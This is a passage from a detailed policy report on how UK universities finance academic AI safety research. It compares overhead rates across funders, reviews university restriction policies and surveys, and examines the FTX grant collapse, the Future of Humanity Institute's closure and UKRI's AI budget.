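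| Funder and terms | Grant with £100,000 more computing | Share of full cost |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences, with professor's time | £202,200 | 82% |
| Coefficient Giving, with professor's time | £200,200 | 81% |
| UKRI | £198,400 | 80% |
| AISI Alignment Project, 20 percent of labour costs | £196,400 | 79% |
| UK charity, directly incurred costs only | £170,000 | 69% |

With the staffing in the example, Coefficient Giving would pay more than UKRI if computing and travel cost more than £104,000. A 10 percent cap is therefore much less of a problem for a group that trains or tests large models than for one that spends nearly all its money on mathematicians' salaries.

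## Why universities restrict grants with low overheads

The university would have to cover £57,800 of the £148,000 example project on Coefficient Giving's terms, almost twice as much as on UKRI's. Some universities restrict grants like this because they have less money to cover the gap. But the grant would bring in £20,200 more than the project adds to the university's spending, so refusing it would save money only in some circumstances.

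### The argument for caution

The argument for caution is that a grant with low overheads leaves more of the full economic cost uncovered, and the university has to pay the difference from a surplus on something else. That surplus has shrunk, so on this argument the university should refuse such grants or limit how many it accepts.

Grants that limit overheads to 10 percent usually leave universities with a larger shortfall than research-council grants do, but not always for projects that spend heavily on computing. A university that ruled out every funder with such a limit would turn away some projects that recover as much as they would under a research-council grant.

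The University of Reading's *Pricing policy* says that charity law allows a university to make up a funding shortfall only if it is satisfied that this serves its charitable purposes and its own interests. Reading approves some standard terms in advance, such as UKRI's. For other projects, heads of school must weigh the benefits against the shortfall. Research to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm should meet the legal test fairly easily if the university can publish the results.

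The loss may fall on a department rather than the whole university. Imperial College London's *Financial Regulations* (2024) charge any overspend or under-recovery to departmental funds. Imperial's costing policy defines under-recovery as a price below the full economic cost. If the term means the same in the regulations, a head of department who accepted the example project on Coefficient Giving's terms could face a charge of £57,800, even though the university would end the year with more cash. The head of department would then have more reason than the finance director to refuse the grant.

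The evidence that the surplus has shrunk is mixed. Nationally, the surplus on overseas teaching was still growing in 2024–25, and the sharp fall in recruitment came in autumn 2026. But in a survey for the Innovation and Research Caucus' *University Financial Health and Implications in England* (2025), most institutions of every type reported a deficit or a smaller surplus. Of these, under 5 percent had increased their borrowing over the previous year, about a quarter had tried to sell land or other assets, and more than three-quarters were looking for new sources of income. A shortage of money doesn't always make a university cautious, because it also gives the university a reason to accept any grant that pays more than it adds to spending.

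A university that can't afford the gap between a grant and the full cost of the research has alternatives to refusing the grant. For commercial research priced below full cost, Imperial College London's *Costing and Pricing of Externally Funded Research* (2022) allows a department to record where the subsidy will come from, reduce the scope of the work, accept the money as a one-off, accept it but discourage similar agreements, or decline. Imperial is more lenient with charities, accepting that they usually pay only directly incurred costs and requiring no special justification for their standard terms.

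### The marginal-cost reply

The marginal cost of a project is the extra spending it causes, which is £70,000 in the example. If a grant covers that, refusing it saves no cash, unless the project uses scarce space or staff time, or displaces a grant that pays more.

Some universities accept much of this reasoning. Queen Mary University of London's *Research Grants and Contracts Overhead Policy and Governance* describes directly allocated costs, such as professors' time and buildings, as arising "whether or not the project takes place". Bournemouth University expects a funder's money to cover every new cost of a project, and ideally to contribute something towards existing staff and overheads. It also sets minimum recovery rates for different types of funder. It chose these rates to match what funders actually pay, because its old thresholds were unrealistic.

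The table shows that the money left over from each grant depends heavily on whether the university has spare capacity. The middle column gives the amount left after the £70,000 of new spending in the example project. The last column assumes the university must also spend £12,000 to replace the professor's time and £11,000 on extra space.

| Funder and terms | With spare staff time and space | With neither |
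|---|---|---|
| UKRI | +£48,400 | +£25,400 |
| AISI Alignment Project, 20 percent of labour costs | +£26,400 | +£3,400 |
| Coefficient Giving, with professor's time | +£20,200 | −£2,800 |
| Coefficient Giving, without professor's time | +£7,000 | −£16,000 |
| UK charity, directly incurred costs only | £0 | −£23,000 |

If the university had neither spare staff time nor spare space, the project would cost it slightly more than Coefficient Giving's grant paid. A university that valued the research could accept a loss this small, but twenty such projects would lose £56,000 a year. They might also require more administrators, whose cost the table leaves out.

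Accepting a grant can also displace another that would be better for the university's finances. Suppose the professor has time for only one project and must choose between a firm offer from Coefficient Giving and an application to UKRI. With spare capacity, waiting for UKRI would pay better on average only if that application had more than a 42 percent chance of success. If the professor has not yet applied to either funder, UKRI is the better financial choice unless the application to Coefficient Giving is at least 2.4 times as likely to succeed. Universities therefore have a stronger financial reason to steer researchers before they apply than to refuse a grant that researchers have already won.

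A low price may also weaken the university's position in later negotiations. The University of Birmingham warns its colleges about "pricing precedents", both within the college and with a particular funder. This is a good reason not to give a discount to a company that could pay more. The concern matters less with Coefficient Giving, which publishes its limit and applies it to all universities, so other funders learn little when one more university accepts it.

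Funders can use the marginal-cost argument to defend low overheads. With £1 million, a foundation could fund eleven projects like the example at £90,200 each, but only six at full economic cost. An old Times Higher Education editorial similarly argued that research councils and charities would fund less research if they paid full costs from the same budgets. However, funders get the extra projects only as long as universities have the capacity to take them on.

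### What the surveys found

Universities UK and ARMA, the research managers' association, both surveyed their members in March 2025. Universities UK heard from 60 institutions, mostly through their finance directors, and ARMA from 86 respondents, typically in senior research management. Universities UK's *Research at risk* reports both surveys.

| Measure | Survey | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
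| Choosing not to bid for some opportunities | ARMA | 35% | 48% | – |
| Restricting some types of funding | ARMA | 29% | 41% | – |
| Had already cut some academic research | Universities UK | 14% | 19% | 31% |

In ARMA's 2025 survey, 45 percent of respondents also said their institutions were updating their policies on overheads and institutional contributions. Asked which types of funding the restrictions focused on, 55 percent named charities and 32 percent fellowships. Universities UK attributes this largely to low cost recovery, but also to conditions that make a bid hard to support. One respondent mentioned schemes that expect matched funding or a permanent post for the researcher. A university might refuse a scheme that expects a permanent post, even one with generous overheads, because the post could commit the university to decades of salary.

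Universities UK labels the 55 percent as a share of survey respondents, so it does not mean that 55 percent of universities restrict charity grants. The question in ARMA's *Financial sustainability of research 2025* (2025) was for people whose institutions were restricting applications or had chosen not to apply because of cost. Respondents could choose several types of funding, or answer that the question did not apply to them. Universities UK does not say whether it counted people who skipped the question or chose "not applicable". If it counted all 86 respondents, about 47 named charities. If it counted only the 41 percent who said they were restricting some types of funding, about 19 did, or 22 percent of the whole sample.

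The answer is also a poor guide to American philanthropy, because the questionnaire listed "international funders or foundations" separately from charities, and Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences fit the international category better. Charities and fellowships were the most common answers, so at most 32 percent named international funders, whichever base Universities UK used to calculate the percentage.

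Both samples are small, and respondents chose whether to reply. Research managers who were worried about money may have been more likely to answer ARMA's survey. Kernohan's *Efficiency savings will have a lasting impact on research capacity* describes the respondents as members from 86 institutions, but Universities UK describes them as 86 members, some of whom could work at the same university. Even if ARMA had drawn 86 people at random, the 41 percent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The rise from 29 percent could be partly due to chance, although it fits what universities say about their finances.

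The questions also don't measure how much research is affected. A university that turned down one small fellowship and one that stopped all applications to charities could both say they were restricting funding. The questions also don't show whether a university replaced the bids it gave up with bids for grants that cover more of their costs.

Universities UK repeated its survey in March and April 2026, and 48 members (34 percent) replied, according to Advance HE's *Governance News Alert*. The proportion that had cut academic research rose to 31 percent, but neither Advance HE nor Times Higher Education's *Two in five universities considering mergers as majority cut jobs* (2026) gives a figure for restrictions on particular funders. ARMA's 2026 workshops suggest that charity funding remains a problem. In ARMA's *Financial sustainability of research* (2026), one participant calls it "a huge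 point of contention" and complains that the charity support in QR falls far short of covering the gap. The comments come from about 60 people who chose to attend, so they can't show whether restrictions have become more common since 2025.

The complaint long predates the present shortage of money. In Times Higher Education's *Universities ‘decline charity research grants due to fall in public funding’* (2015), the head of the Association of Medical Research Charities warned that universities would always take money from large charities but might reject it from smaller ones, and said this was already happening at some institutions. The article does not name a rejected grant. Universities in England and Northern Ireland still received £1,175 million from UK charities in 2024–25, so any restrictions they had introduced by then had not ended charity funding. Grants last several years, so restrictions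 introduced in 2025 may take time to affect this income.

### How universities apply restrictions

A university can restrict low-overhead grants without banning any funder by setting a minimum overhead rate and requiring a senior manager to approve anything lower. *University research funding and the importance of overheads*, a St George's, University of London document from before the university's merger with City, gives a minimum that depends on how the funder chooses its projects.

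| Type of funder | Minimum overheads at St George's |
|---|---|
| Charity with open competition and peer review | None |
| Charity without them | 25% of direct costs |
| Research council or government | 25% of direct costs |
| Large company | 50% of direct costs or 120% of full economic cost, whichever is greater |

St George's asks for no overheads from charities that run open competitions, because their grants bring it additional QR, which it puts at 23 percent of direct costs. Grants from charities that choose projects privately bring no additional QR, so the university asks those charities for overheads of about the same amount. The University of Reading makes a similar distinction for studentships. It suggests minimum overheads of £4,200 a year for office-based projects in its science schools, but exempts research councils, government and charities with open competitions.

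Under a policy like this, how an AI safety funder chooses its projects could matter as much as its overhead rate. St George's would require no minimum overhead if Coefficient Giving awarded the example grant through open competition and peer review, but would want 25 percent if a programme officer arranged it directly with the professor.

Whether the grant met the 25 percent minimum would depend on how the university classified the professor's time. Queen Mary calculates overheads as the whole grant minus directly incurred costs, so the £12,000 for the professor counts as overheads. Coefficient Giving's £90,200 would then include £20,200 of overheads, or 29 percent of the £70,000 of directly incurred costs, and the grant would pass. If the university counted the professor's time as a direct cost, overheads would be only 10 percent and the grant would fail. An application that left out the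 professor's time would fail on either definition.

An application that falls below the minimum can still go ahead. At St George's, the director of the research office can agree to a lower rate, and only the deputy vice-chancellor can finally decline a project. Queen Mary tells its staff to return certain applications with inappropriate overheads, but senior managers "will not refuse reasonable requests" for an exception. It also accepts that charities usually pay no overheads. It discourages researchers from approaching only one named charity, the Rosetrees Trust, because some of the trust's standard terms are restrictive.

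If a researcher at Queen Mary submits a bid without registering it and the overheads turn out to be below the minimum, the university can cancel the grant or make the school pay the difference. The university also reviews each school's overheads as a three-year average, so a school can accept a few grants with low overheads if others have higher ones. An AI safety group in a computing department with many industrial contracts might therefore find it easier to accept philanthropic money than one in a philosophy department that relies on charities.

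Exceptions appear to be common. Participants in the ARMA workshops complained that universities waived overheads too easily and that senior academics pressured the staff who prepare costings. One suggested marking funders red, amber or green according to how much of the cost they cover, so that researchers could see the consequences before choosing where to apply. Another said that even a small contribution from charities, such as a fixed percentage or payment for investigators' time, would make a huge difference. Coefficient Giving already pays a fixed percentage and appears to allow payment for investigators' time, so a university that compared it with British charities rather than UKRI might mark it amber.

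**Company money.** Universities tend to be much stricter with companies than with charities. For the example project, St George's would require at least £177,600 from a large company, and Queen Mary would normally ask for £148,000 to £162,800 if the professor had designed the research. If an AI developer offered the same £90,200 as Coefficient Giving, either university would normally ask for more. The rules make sense for research that helps a company's products, but they could obstruct safety research that the company wants academics to publish freely. Companies that contribute to the Alignment Project probably avoid the problem, because the university receives its grant from AISI.

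### Gifts and research grants

A funder can also support research through a gift, which gives the university more freedom in how it uses the money. Imperial College London's *Classification and Management of Research Funding* (2021) classes money as a research grant if the funder has agreed the scope of the project and attached performance conditions, such as specific results the university must deliver. It classes money as a research donation if the funder only restricts it to a researcher, a department or an area of research.

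The funder's role determines the classification, not what the university spends the money on. If a foundation gave £90,200 for "Professor Smith's work on AI safety" and the professor then decided to run the example project, Imperial would record the money as a donation. The professor could not turn the donation into a research grant by writing a project plan afterwards.

A donation would suit an AI safety group that needed to change direction quickly or keep a researcher employed between grants. But the university might lose the charity support top-up, which would be about £16,200 on the £90,200.

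Whether money counts as a grant or a donation also affects the accounts. Imperial records a grant with performance conditions as income as it spends the money, but records a donation when it receives the money or becomes entitled to it. A large gift for three years of AI safety research could therefore improve the first year's result and leave the university with costs but no matching income in the next two. Imperial also reports donations separately from research grants, so a group funded by gifts would look smaller in the research income figures than it was.

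### Donor vetting and the collapse of FTX

Universities also have reasons for caution unrelated to overheads. Imperial College London's *Financial Regulations Delegation of Authority Schedule* (2024) calls for ethical due diligence on all income, including research grants. A university could reject a donor on ethical grounds even if the donor paid the full economic cost. It could also turn down a donor with an excellent reputation whose grant paid too little towards overheads.

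Public funders can cause difficulties too. Participants in ARMA's workshops complained that ARIA reserves the right to revise bids significantly and then wants projects to start quickly, which is hard to reconcile with university contracting. Others said that rules such as timesheets put people off applying. A research office handling an AI safety grant could be more comfortable with a foundation's simple grant letter than with a public agency's contract.

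The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave universities a reason to worry about philanthropic money. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the main donor to the FTX Future Fund, which supported research to improve humanity's long-term prospects, a category that covers much AI safety work. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the fund opened in February 2022 and had committed $132 million to 262 grants and investments by June. More than $13 million of this was for projects linked to universities, including Cambridge. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned the same day, warning that the fund would probably not honour its commitments.

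Some researchers lost money they were expecting. A doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge had won a grant of $158,000 for fees and living costs, but the fund had not paid it by November. The student's college gave the student until 31 January to find other funding. The student could not find any and left on 1 February, with the place on hold for the rest of the academic year.

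Others had received the money and feared they would have to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing, which for FTX meant payments from mid-August 2022. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients to return money voluntarily and warned of legal action. The University of Toronto decided to return its grant in full, according to The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*.

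The best-documented British repayment came from a charity outside the university system. Effective Ventures Foundation UK, two of whose trustees had roles in FTX's philanthropy, set aside the money it had received from FTX and its affiliates. It obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency, in case the money was the proceeds of crime, and later returned $4.2 million under a settlement. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and properly to protect the charity's funds, but criticised how the charity had handled potential conflicts of interest. The statutory inquiry lasted well over a year, and a university might reasonably fear that kind of scrutiny more than the repayment.

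Having to repay a grant would damage a university's finances more than low overheads do, because the university would lose cash it had already spent. If it finished the example project and then had to return all of Coefficient Giving's £90,200, it would be £70,000 worse off than if it had never started. But if the university has spare capacity, the risk of repayment would have to exceed 22 percent to outweigh the expected financial gain from the grant. The risk seems far lower than that for an established foundation whose donors are solvent. It is a better reason to check where a new donor's money comes from, and to wait for payment before hiring, than to avoid philanthropy altogether.

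### Cases involving AI safety money

None of these surveys, policies or workshop reports names a British university that refused or delayed an AI safety grant because of its low overheads. In the FTX cases, the funder failed, and the universities had not refused the money.

The philanthropically funded Future of Humanity Institute closed at Oxford in 2024, but the university was evidently still willing to take large sums from a funder with a low cap on overheads. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, listed a grant of $5,423,018 to Oxford for its AI Governance Initiative and another of $264,666 for a project on AI and cybersecurity. If the 10 percent limit applied to the larger grant, overheads made up no more than about $493,000 of it.

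These grants show that a university can accept the cap, but they don't show how often the cap discourages applications. Foundations publish the grants they make, but a university has no reason to announce that it persuaded a professor to apply to UKRI instead. Oxford is also unusually wealthy and prominent in AI safety. A university with less money and no established AI safety group might decline the same offer, and probably few people beyond the professor and the research office would know.

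## Whether academic AI safety groups depend on public money

An academic AI safety group depends on public money if most of its income comes from public funders, or if it could not survive the loss of its largest public grant. These tests can give different results. A group that gets 80 percent of its income from eight public grants of equal size would lose only a tenth of its income if one ended. A group that gets 40 percent from a single public grant looks less dependent by the first test, but might have to let several researchers go if that grant ended.

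The professor who leads a group usually has a permanent post and could still supervise doctoral students if every grant ended, so the group would shrink rather than disappear. A reasonable test of whether a group can survive losing a grant is whether it could keep most of its researchers for a year afterwards.

Grant income also leaves out what the university pays. On Coefficient Giving's terms, the university has to pay £57,800 of the cost of the £148,000 example project. Even if the project's grant income was entirely philanthropic, public money would cover 39 percent of the cost if the university paid its share from its block grant, and none if it used overseas students' fees. Nobody can trace the university's contribution to a particular group, so comparisons between groups have to rely on their grants.

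### Where named groups get their money

Universities' accounts do not normally show income by research group, but funders' lists and the groups' own histories show some of it. Each funder lists only its own grants, so a dash in the table does not mean that a group received nothing.

| Group | Public money | Philanthropic money | Company money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford (closed 2024) | €2 million, plus an early EU project | About £18.2 million and $1.8 million | £0.9 million |
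| AI Governance Initiative, Oxford | – | $5.4 million | – |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | – | Several donors | – |
| Centre for Assuring Autonomy, York | £0.46 million, plus a doctoral training centre | £13.9 million | Two doctoral studentships |
| Two teams at King's College London | Up to £0.4 million | – | – |
| Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi, Imperial | Up to £0.2 million | – | – |
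| Shoaib Ehsan and colleagues, Southampton and UCL | Up to £0.2 million | – | – |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including the risks of advanced AI. The funding figures here come from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of FHI's longest-serving researchers. Until 2016, about 60 percent of FHI's money came from the Oxford Martin School, which the entrepreneur James Martin had endowed, and 20 percent from the reinsurance company Amlin. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

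FHI's main public grant was €2 million from the European Research Council. Among the grants whose value Sandberg gives, less than a tenth of the money was public. FHI never spent much of the £13.3 million grant, but even without it the public share would have been only about a fifth.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York studies how to show that robots, vehicles and other AI systems are safe enough to use. This is closer to safety engineering than to alignment research. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* records a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, or about £1.2 million a year. ARIA's award for work on automated driving was £460,000 in total, according to *ARIA TA3*, an entry on Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles grant records.

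The centre would probably survive the loss of the ARIA award. UKRI's funding for a doctoral training centre there is likely to be worth much more. If that funding were worth £10 million, public money would make up about 43 percent of the centre's known funding. Losing the UKRI money would stop the centre from recruiting new groups of students, but the foundation would still pay for other research. The centre's biggest financial risk is probably the end of the foundation's grant in 2028.

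York also shows that philanthropic money can help a group win public money. Lloyd's Register Foundation had supported the work for about six years when UKRI chose York for a doctoral training centre in late 2023. The foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts* describes the UKRI award as going to the programme the foundation already funded.

*Support us*, a fundraising appeal from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says that none of the centre's work would be possible without donors. The centre had little reason to emphasise any public grants there, but the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* confirms that at least one large foundation has paid for its research. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* also invites people to donate online or discuss larger gifts, which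 suggests that the university is not generally cautious about philanthropic money for this kind of work.

The awards in the table come from the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, which lists the 20 projects in the institute's first grant scheme. At King's College London, Yali Du is studying how AI agents cooperate, and Caitlin Bentley is working with two companies on the skills people need to work safely with AI-controlled machines. The Imperial team is developing ways to run AI models on confidential data. The Southampton project is about models that can work out where a photograph was taken, which could threaten people's privacy.

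These groups receive public money, but a list of AISI's grants cannot show what share of their income is public. Du might have a larger grant from a company or a foundation. The list also includes three projects at Oxford, where other groups have been funded mainly by philanthropy, so funding may vary even within one university.

A British university is listed first on 17 of the 20 projects that received these grants. The other three grants went to a health technology company, the Alan Turing Institute and the Health and Safety Executive's research centre. At the maximum of £200,000 each, the whole scheme would have cost £4 million, less than a third of the foundation's grant to York.

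### Why the Future of Humanity Institute closed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in April 2024 even though philanthropists had given it more money than it could spend. Its income did not depend on public funders, but the institute still depended on Oxford to employ its staff and accept its grants.

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, stopped it from raising money and hiring people. Many researchers left over the next three years. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of those who remained.

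Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that, according to Bostrom, Oxford said it closed the institute because it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage it. Oxford has not contradicted this, but in its public statement it said only that it regularly reviews how it organises research. The institute itself blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

FHI wanted to hire quickly and work with companies and non-profits, while the faculty had slower procedures and cared more about publications in leading philosophy journals. FHI had also become larger than the faculty. Sandberg recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

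FHI contributed to the problem. Ough quotes an online post in which a former staff member wrote that the institute had suffered heavily for being uncooperative. Another criticised Bostrom's management in a resignation letter. In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996, for which he had apologised. The investigation found in his favour, and the university said the matter had played no part in the closure.

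None of these accounts lists low overheads as a cause. Low overheads could still have contributed indirectly, because overheads help to pay for administrators. If Open Philanthropy's 10 percent limit applied to the £13.3 million, the grant included at most £1.2 million for overheads, and some of that would have had to cover buildings and central services. Higher overheads might have allowed the faculty to hire more people to process contracts and appointments.

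But a shortage of overheads does not explain the freeze very well. A faculty worried about subsidising research could have refused new grants with low overheads while letting FHI spend the money it already had. The faculty also restricted hiring, which left much of the largest donation in its history unspent. The Global Priorities Institute, which was in the same faculty and which Ough describes as similar but more conventionally academic, outlasted FHI. This suggests that FHI's relations with the faculty mattered more than the faculty's finances.

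Much of this evidence does not include the university's account. Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its history. Ough interviewed many of its former staff, but the faculty's chair declined to comment. Ough's magazine also receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder. The faculty may have had financial concerns that it never made public.

Ough also describes a philanthropic grant that Oxford did not accept. A donor offered to fund an expansion of FHI's Covid-19 forecasting, but accepting the money was too difficult administratively, partly because FHI would have used it to hire software engineers from outside the university. The grant was not for AI safety, and there is no suggestion that the overheads were too low.

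### The Alignment Project and mixed funding

It's often hard to say whether a grant is public or private. The Alignment Project's 60 grants averaged about £450,000. If AISI spread each funder's money evenly across them, about £93,000 of the average grant came from OpenAI.

OpenAI provided about a fifth of the fund, and the public share is probably well under four-fifths. The AI Security Institute announced £12 million of additional money in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, but did not say how much of the other £6.4 million came from Microsoft, philanthropists, investors or the Australian government. The £15 million available at the launch also combined public and private money, and some of the public money may have come from Canada.

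AISI's announcement does not give the amount that went to British universities. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first 60 projects came from eight countries. If British universities had a third of the projects, and these were of average size, they would have received £9 million. With half the projects, they would have received £13.5 million. One overseas grant, to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, pays for five full-time researchers for two years (ELLIS Institute, 2026). Non-profits and companies could also apply, according to AISI, so some of the British money may have gone to them.

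The University of York used public and private money to fund a centre for research on safe autonomous systems. It secured £10.5 million from Research England and another £24.5 million in matched funding from companies and philanthropists. Public money paid for only 30 percent of the building, but the private partners might not have contributed without it. DNV, a company that assesses the safety of ships and other technology, also supports research at York. Its *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* describes a project that will support two doctoral students in York's training centre, which is publicly funded through UKRI.

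A mixed grant can make a group dependent on a public decision even if much of the money is private. If AISI decided not to run another round of the Alignment Project, researchers would lose a route to OpenAI's money as well as the government's. They could approach OpenAI directly, but many universities would then apply their stricter rules for company funding.

### UKRI's AI budget

UKRI's planned spending on AI research is large and growing quickly, but most of it is not for safety. The table shows UKRI's budget for AI research as a government priority and its separate budget for supporting AI companies.

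| Financial year | AI research (£ million) | Support for AI companies (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | 143 | 101 |
| 2027–28 | 254 | 109 |
| 2028–29 | 340 | 115 |
| 2029–30 | 397 | 127 |
| Total | 1,133 | 452 |

UKRI plans to increase its total spending on strategic priorities by £252 million between 2026–27 and 2029–30. The AI research budget rises by £254 million over the same period, so the other priorities together will receive slightly less. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) identified AI as the biggest beneficiary of the new budget.

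There is no separate figure for AI safety. The priorities in UKRI's AI strategy are new technology, scientific uses of AI, skills, business adoption, infrastructure, and responsible and trustworthy AI. The last of these includes work on regulation, technical standards and public trust as well as research on safety, explainability and bias. The head of UKRI's AI programme mentions alignment as an issue UKRI needs to understand, but does not commit any money to it.

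Even a small share of the AI research budget could make a considerable difference to a field as small as AI safety. If 5 percent went to safety, the field would receive £7 million in 2026–27 and £20 million in 2029–30. A group working on explainable AI might benefit without describing its work as AI safety.

The increase will help less with research on subjects that academics choose themselves. EPSRC's budget for this is almost flat, rising from £292 million in 2026–27 to £295 million in 2029–30. A mathematician who wants to study an unfashionable approach to alignment may therefore benefit little, while a team whose work fits one of UKRI's AI programmes could have several new opportunities.

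### Other reasons for relying on public money

If some AI safety groups do get most of their income from public funders, overhead rates are one possible reason, but public funders may also offer more money. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million (roughly £9 million) on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's first round was three times as large. The comparison is uneven, because Open Philanthropy makes grants every year and also funds other kinds of AI safety work. Still, the larger sum might lead a researcher to apply to AISI without thinking about overheads.

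The government's priorities also influence what researchers propose. An academic who already works on software verification can present a new project as AI safety when ARIA or AISI offers money for it. The academic's group would then depend more on public funding because new money became available, not because its university had discouraged applications to foundations.

Donors and researchers may also prefer independent non-profits. FHI's largest team worked on the rules and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. In 2021 the team left Oxford and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. An independent organisation can set its own salaries and hire without a faculty's approval, whereas FHI had to fit new staff into Oxford's pay scales.

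These departures affect the figures for the groups that remain. Suppose a university has two AI safety teams with the same income, one funded entirely by philanthropists and the other entirely by the government. Public money provides half of their combined income. If the philanthropically funded team becomes an independent charity, the public share of the university's AI safety income rises to 100 percent, although neither team has changed its funders. A survey that covered only university groups would not show that the departure caused the rise.

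It's difficult to separate these explanations by looking at when groups changed funders. University finances worsened after 2023, AISI announced its first grants in 2024, and the Alignment Project opened in 2025, so a rise in public funding over those years would fit any of the explanations.

Comparing different kinds of projects would be more useful. Philanthropic grants that limit overheads to 10 percent can cover as large a share of a project's full cost as UKRI grants do if the project spends heavily on computing. If overheads are the main reason groups rely on public money, those that run large experiments should get more of their income from philanthropy than groups of mathematicians at the same universities. If they don't, the size of the grants or the government's priorities would be a better explanation. The comparison would have to allow for donors who prefer experimental work for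 other reasons.

### Short grants and changes of policy

Public grants for AI safety are often short. The projects in AISI's first scheme were due to run for about a year. If a university took three months to recruit a researcher, only nine months would be left for the research, and the researcher would soon have to look for another job. A second grant would be far from certain, since AISI funded 20 of more than 300 applications, or less than 7 percent.

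Philanthropic grants do not necessarily offer more security. FHI's researchers also had temporary contracts, and its first donation paid for a few people for only three years. But the foundation's grant to York covers more than a decade, so the centre can plan research that would not fit into a one-year project.

Public funders can also change their plans quickly. ARIA had intended to spend £18 million on a non-profit organisation that would adapt AI systems for its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says it offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to write full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the competition.

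The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the most capable AI models had improved faster than expected. ARIA no longer needed to pay a team to develop many of the capabilities it wanted, because it expected companies to produce them soon anyway. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would have won.

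According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the £18 million went to the part of the programme that develops mathematical tools. The money therefore stayed in AI safety, and this may have been a sensible use of it. Some university mathematicians may have gained from the change. But a team that had spent months preparing for the cancelled competition might not have been able to do the new work, and would then have had to find another way to pay its staff.

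Researchers who hoped to apply to the Alignment Project could face a similar problem, because the second round, planned for summer 2026, is now unlikely to happen that year. A group that had delayed other applications in order to prepare for it might have lost half a year, although it might be able to reuse some of the work in an application to another AISI scheme.

The number of awards UKRI made across all subjects fell from 7,606 in 2023–24 to 3,567 in 2025–26, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026). The number of applications it assessed fell by only about a third, from 28,177 to 19,082. UKRI attributes the fall in awards partly to pausing some calls and committing less money in advance, and partly to the move between government spending periods. The figures include grants to companies, so they don't show how universities fared, and some of the fall may be temporary.

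The remaining awards are larger, averaging £1.43 million in 2025–26 compared with £1.19 million in 2022–23. UKRI's £118,400 for the example project would be about a twelfth of the new average. If UKRI continues to make fewer and larger awards, a professor with one researcher may have to join a bigger consortium, while a large group could compete for a grant on its own. But the large group would lose more funding when that grant ended.

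Funding can also change what a group studies. In its early years, FHI had too little philanthropic money, and one member complained that chasing "academic funding pots" forced it to do less relevant work. An EU grant, for example, paid for research on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Company money had much the same effect. Amlin paid FHI to study risks in the insurance industry, which Sandberg considered useful but "not a natural fit" for the institute. Open Philanthropy's unrestricted grants gave FHI the most freedom, but by then it needed the faculty's permission to hire staff.

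## Proposals to cover more of the cost

Most proposals to cover more of the cost of university research would move the shortfall to someone else. The table shows how each would affect the £148,000 example project, which needs people and computing but no laboratory.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Share of full cost now | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI pays 100 percent | Applicants who miss out, if the budget is fixed | 80% | 100% |
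| More QR funding | Government | 80% on a UKRI grant | 80%, plus anything the university passes on |
| Charity support at 33p in the pound | Government | 72% on an eligible Coefficient Giving grant | 81% |
| Coefficient Giving allows 15 percent for overheads | The funder | 61% | 64% |
| Coefficient Giving accepts estates as a direct cost | The funder | 61% | 69% |
| A nonprofit hosts the project | The funder | 61% | Depends on the nonprofit's own costs |

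### A higher UKRI rate

When funders pay 80 percent of the full economic cost, £100 million of grants supports £125 million of research. Paying 100 percent would mean the same money supported a fifth less. If all of UKRI's £815 million for applicant-led research in 2026–27 went on grants at the standard 80 percent rate, raising the rate to 100 percent while supporting the same volume of research would cost another £204 million a year, more than two-thirds of EPSRC's budget for applicant-led research.

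UKRI has little spare money to cover more of the cost. Its chief executive, Ian Chapman, told a House of Lords committee in July 2026 that most research councils have flat budgets, according to *Update on the new UKRI strategy and delivery plan* (2026) by the Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research spending. The same month, UKRI announced in its *Open letter to research and innovation community July 2026* (2026) that all the other councils would defer some activity over three years to help pay for the Science and Technology Facilities Council, whose costs had outgrown its budget.

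The UK government's *Post 16 Education and Skills white paper*, published in October 2025, promises to improve cost recovery and accepts that this may mean "funding a lower volume of research but at a more sustainable level". In return, the government expects universities to cost their bids accurately, charge companies market rates and do only as much self-funded research as they can afford. None of the measures the white paper lists for research grants raises the 80 percent rate.

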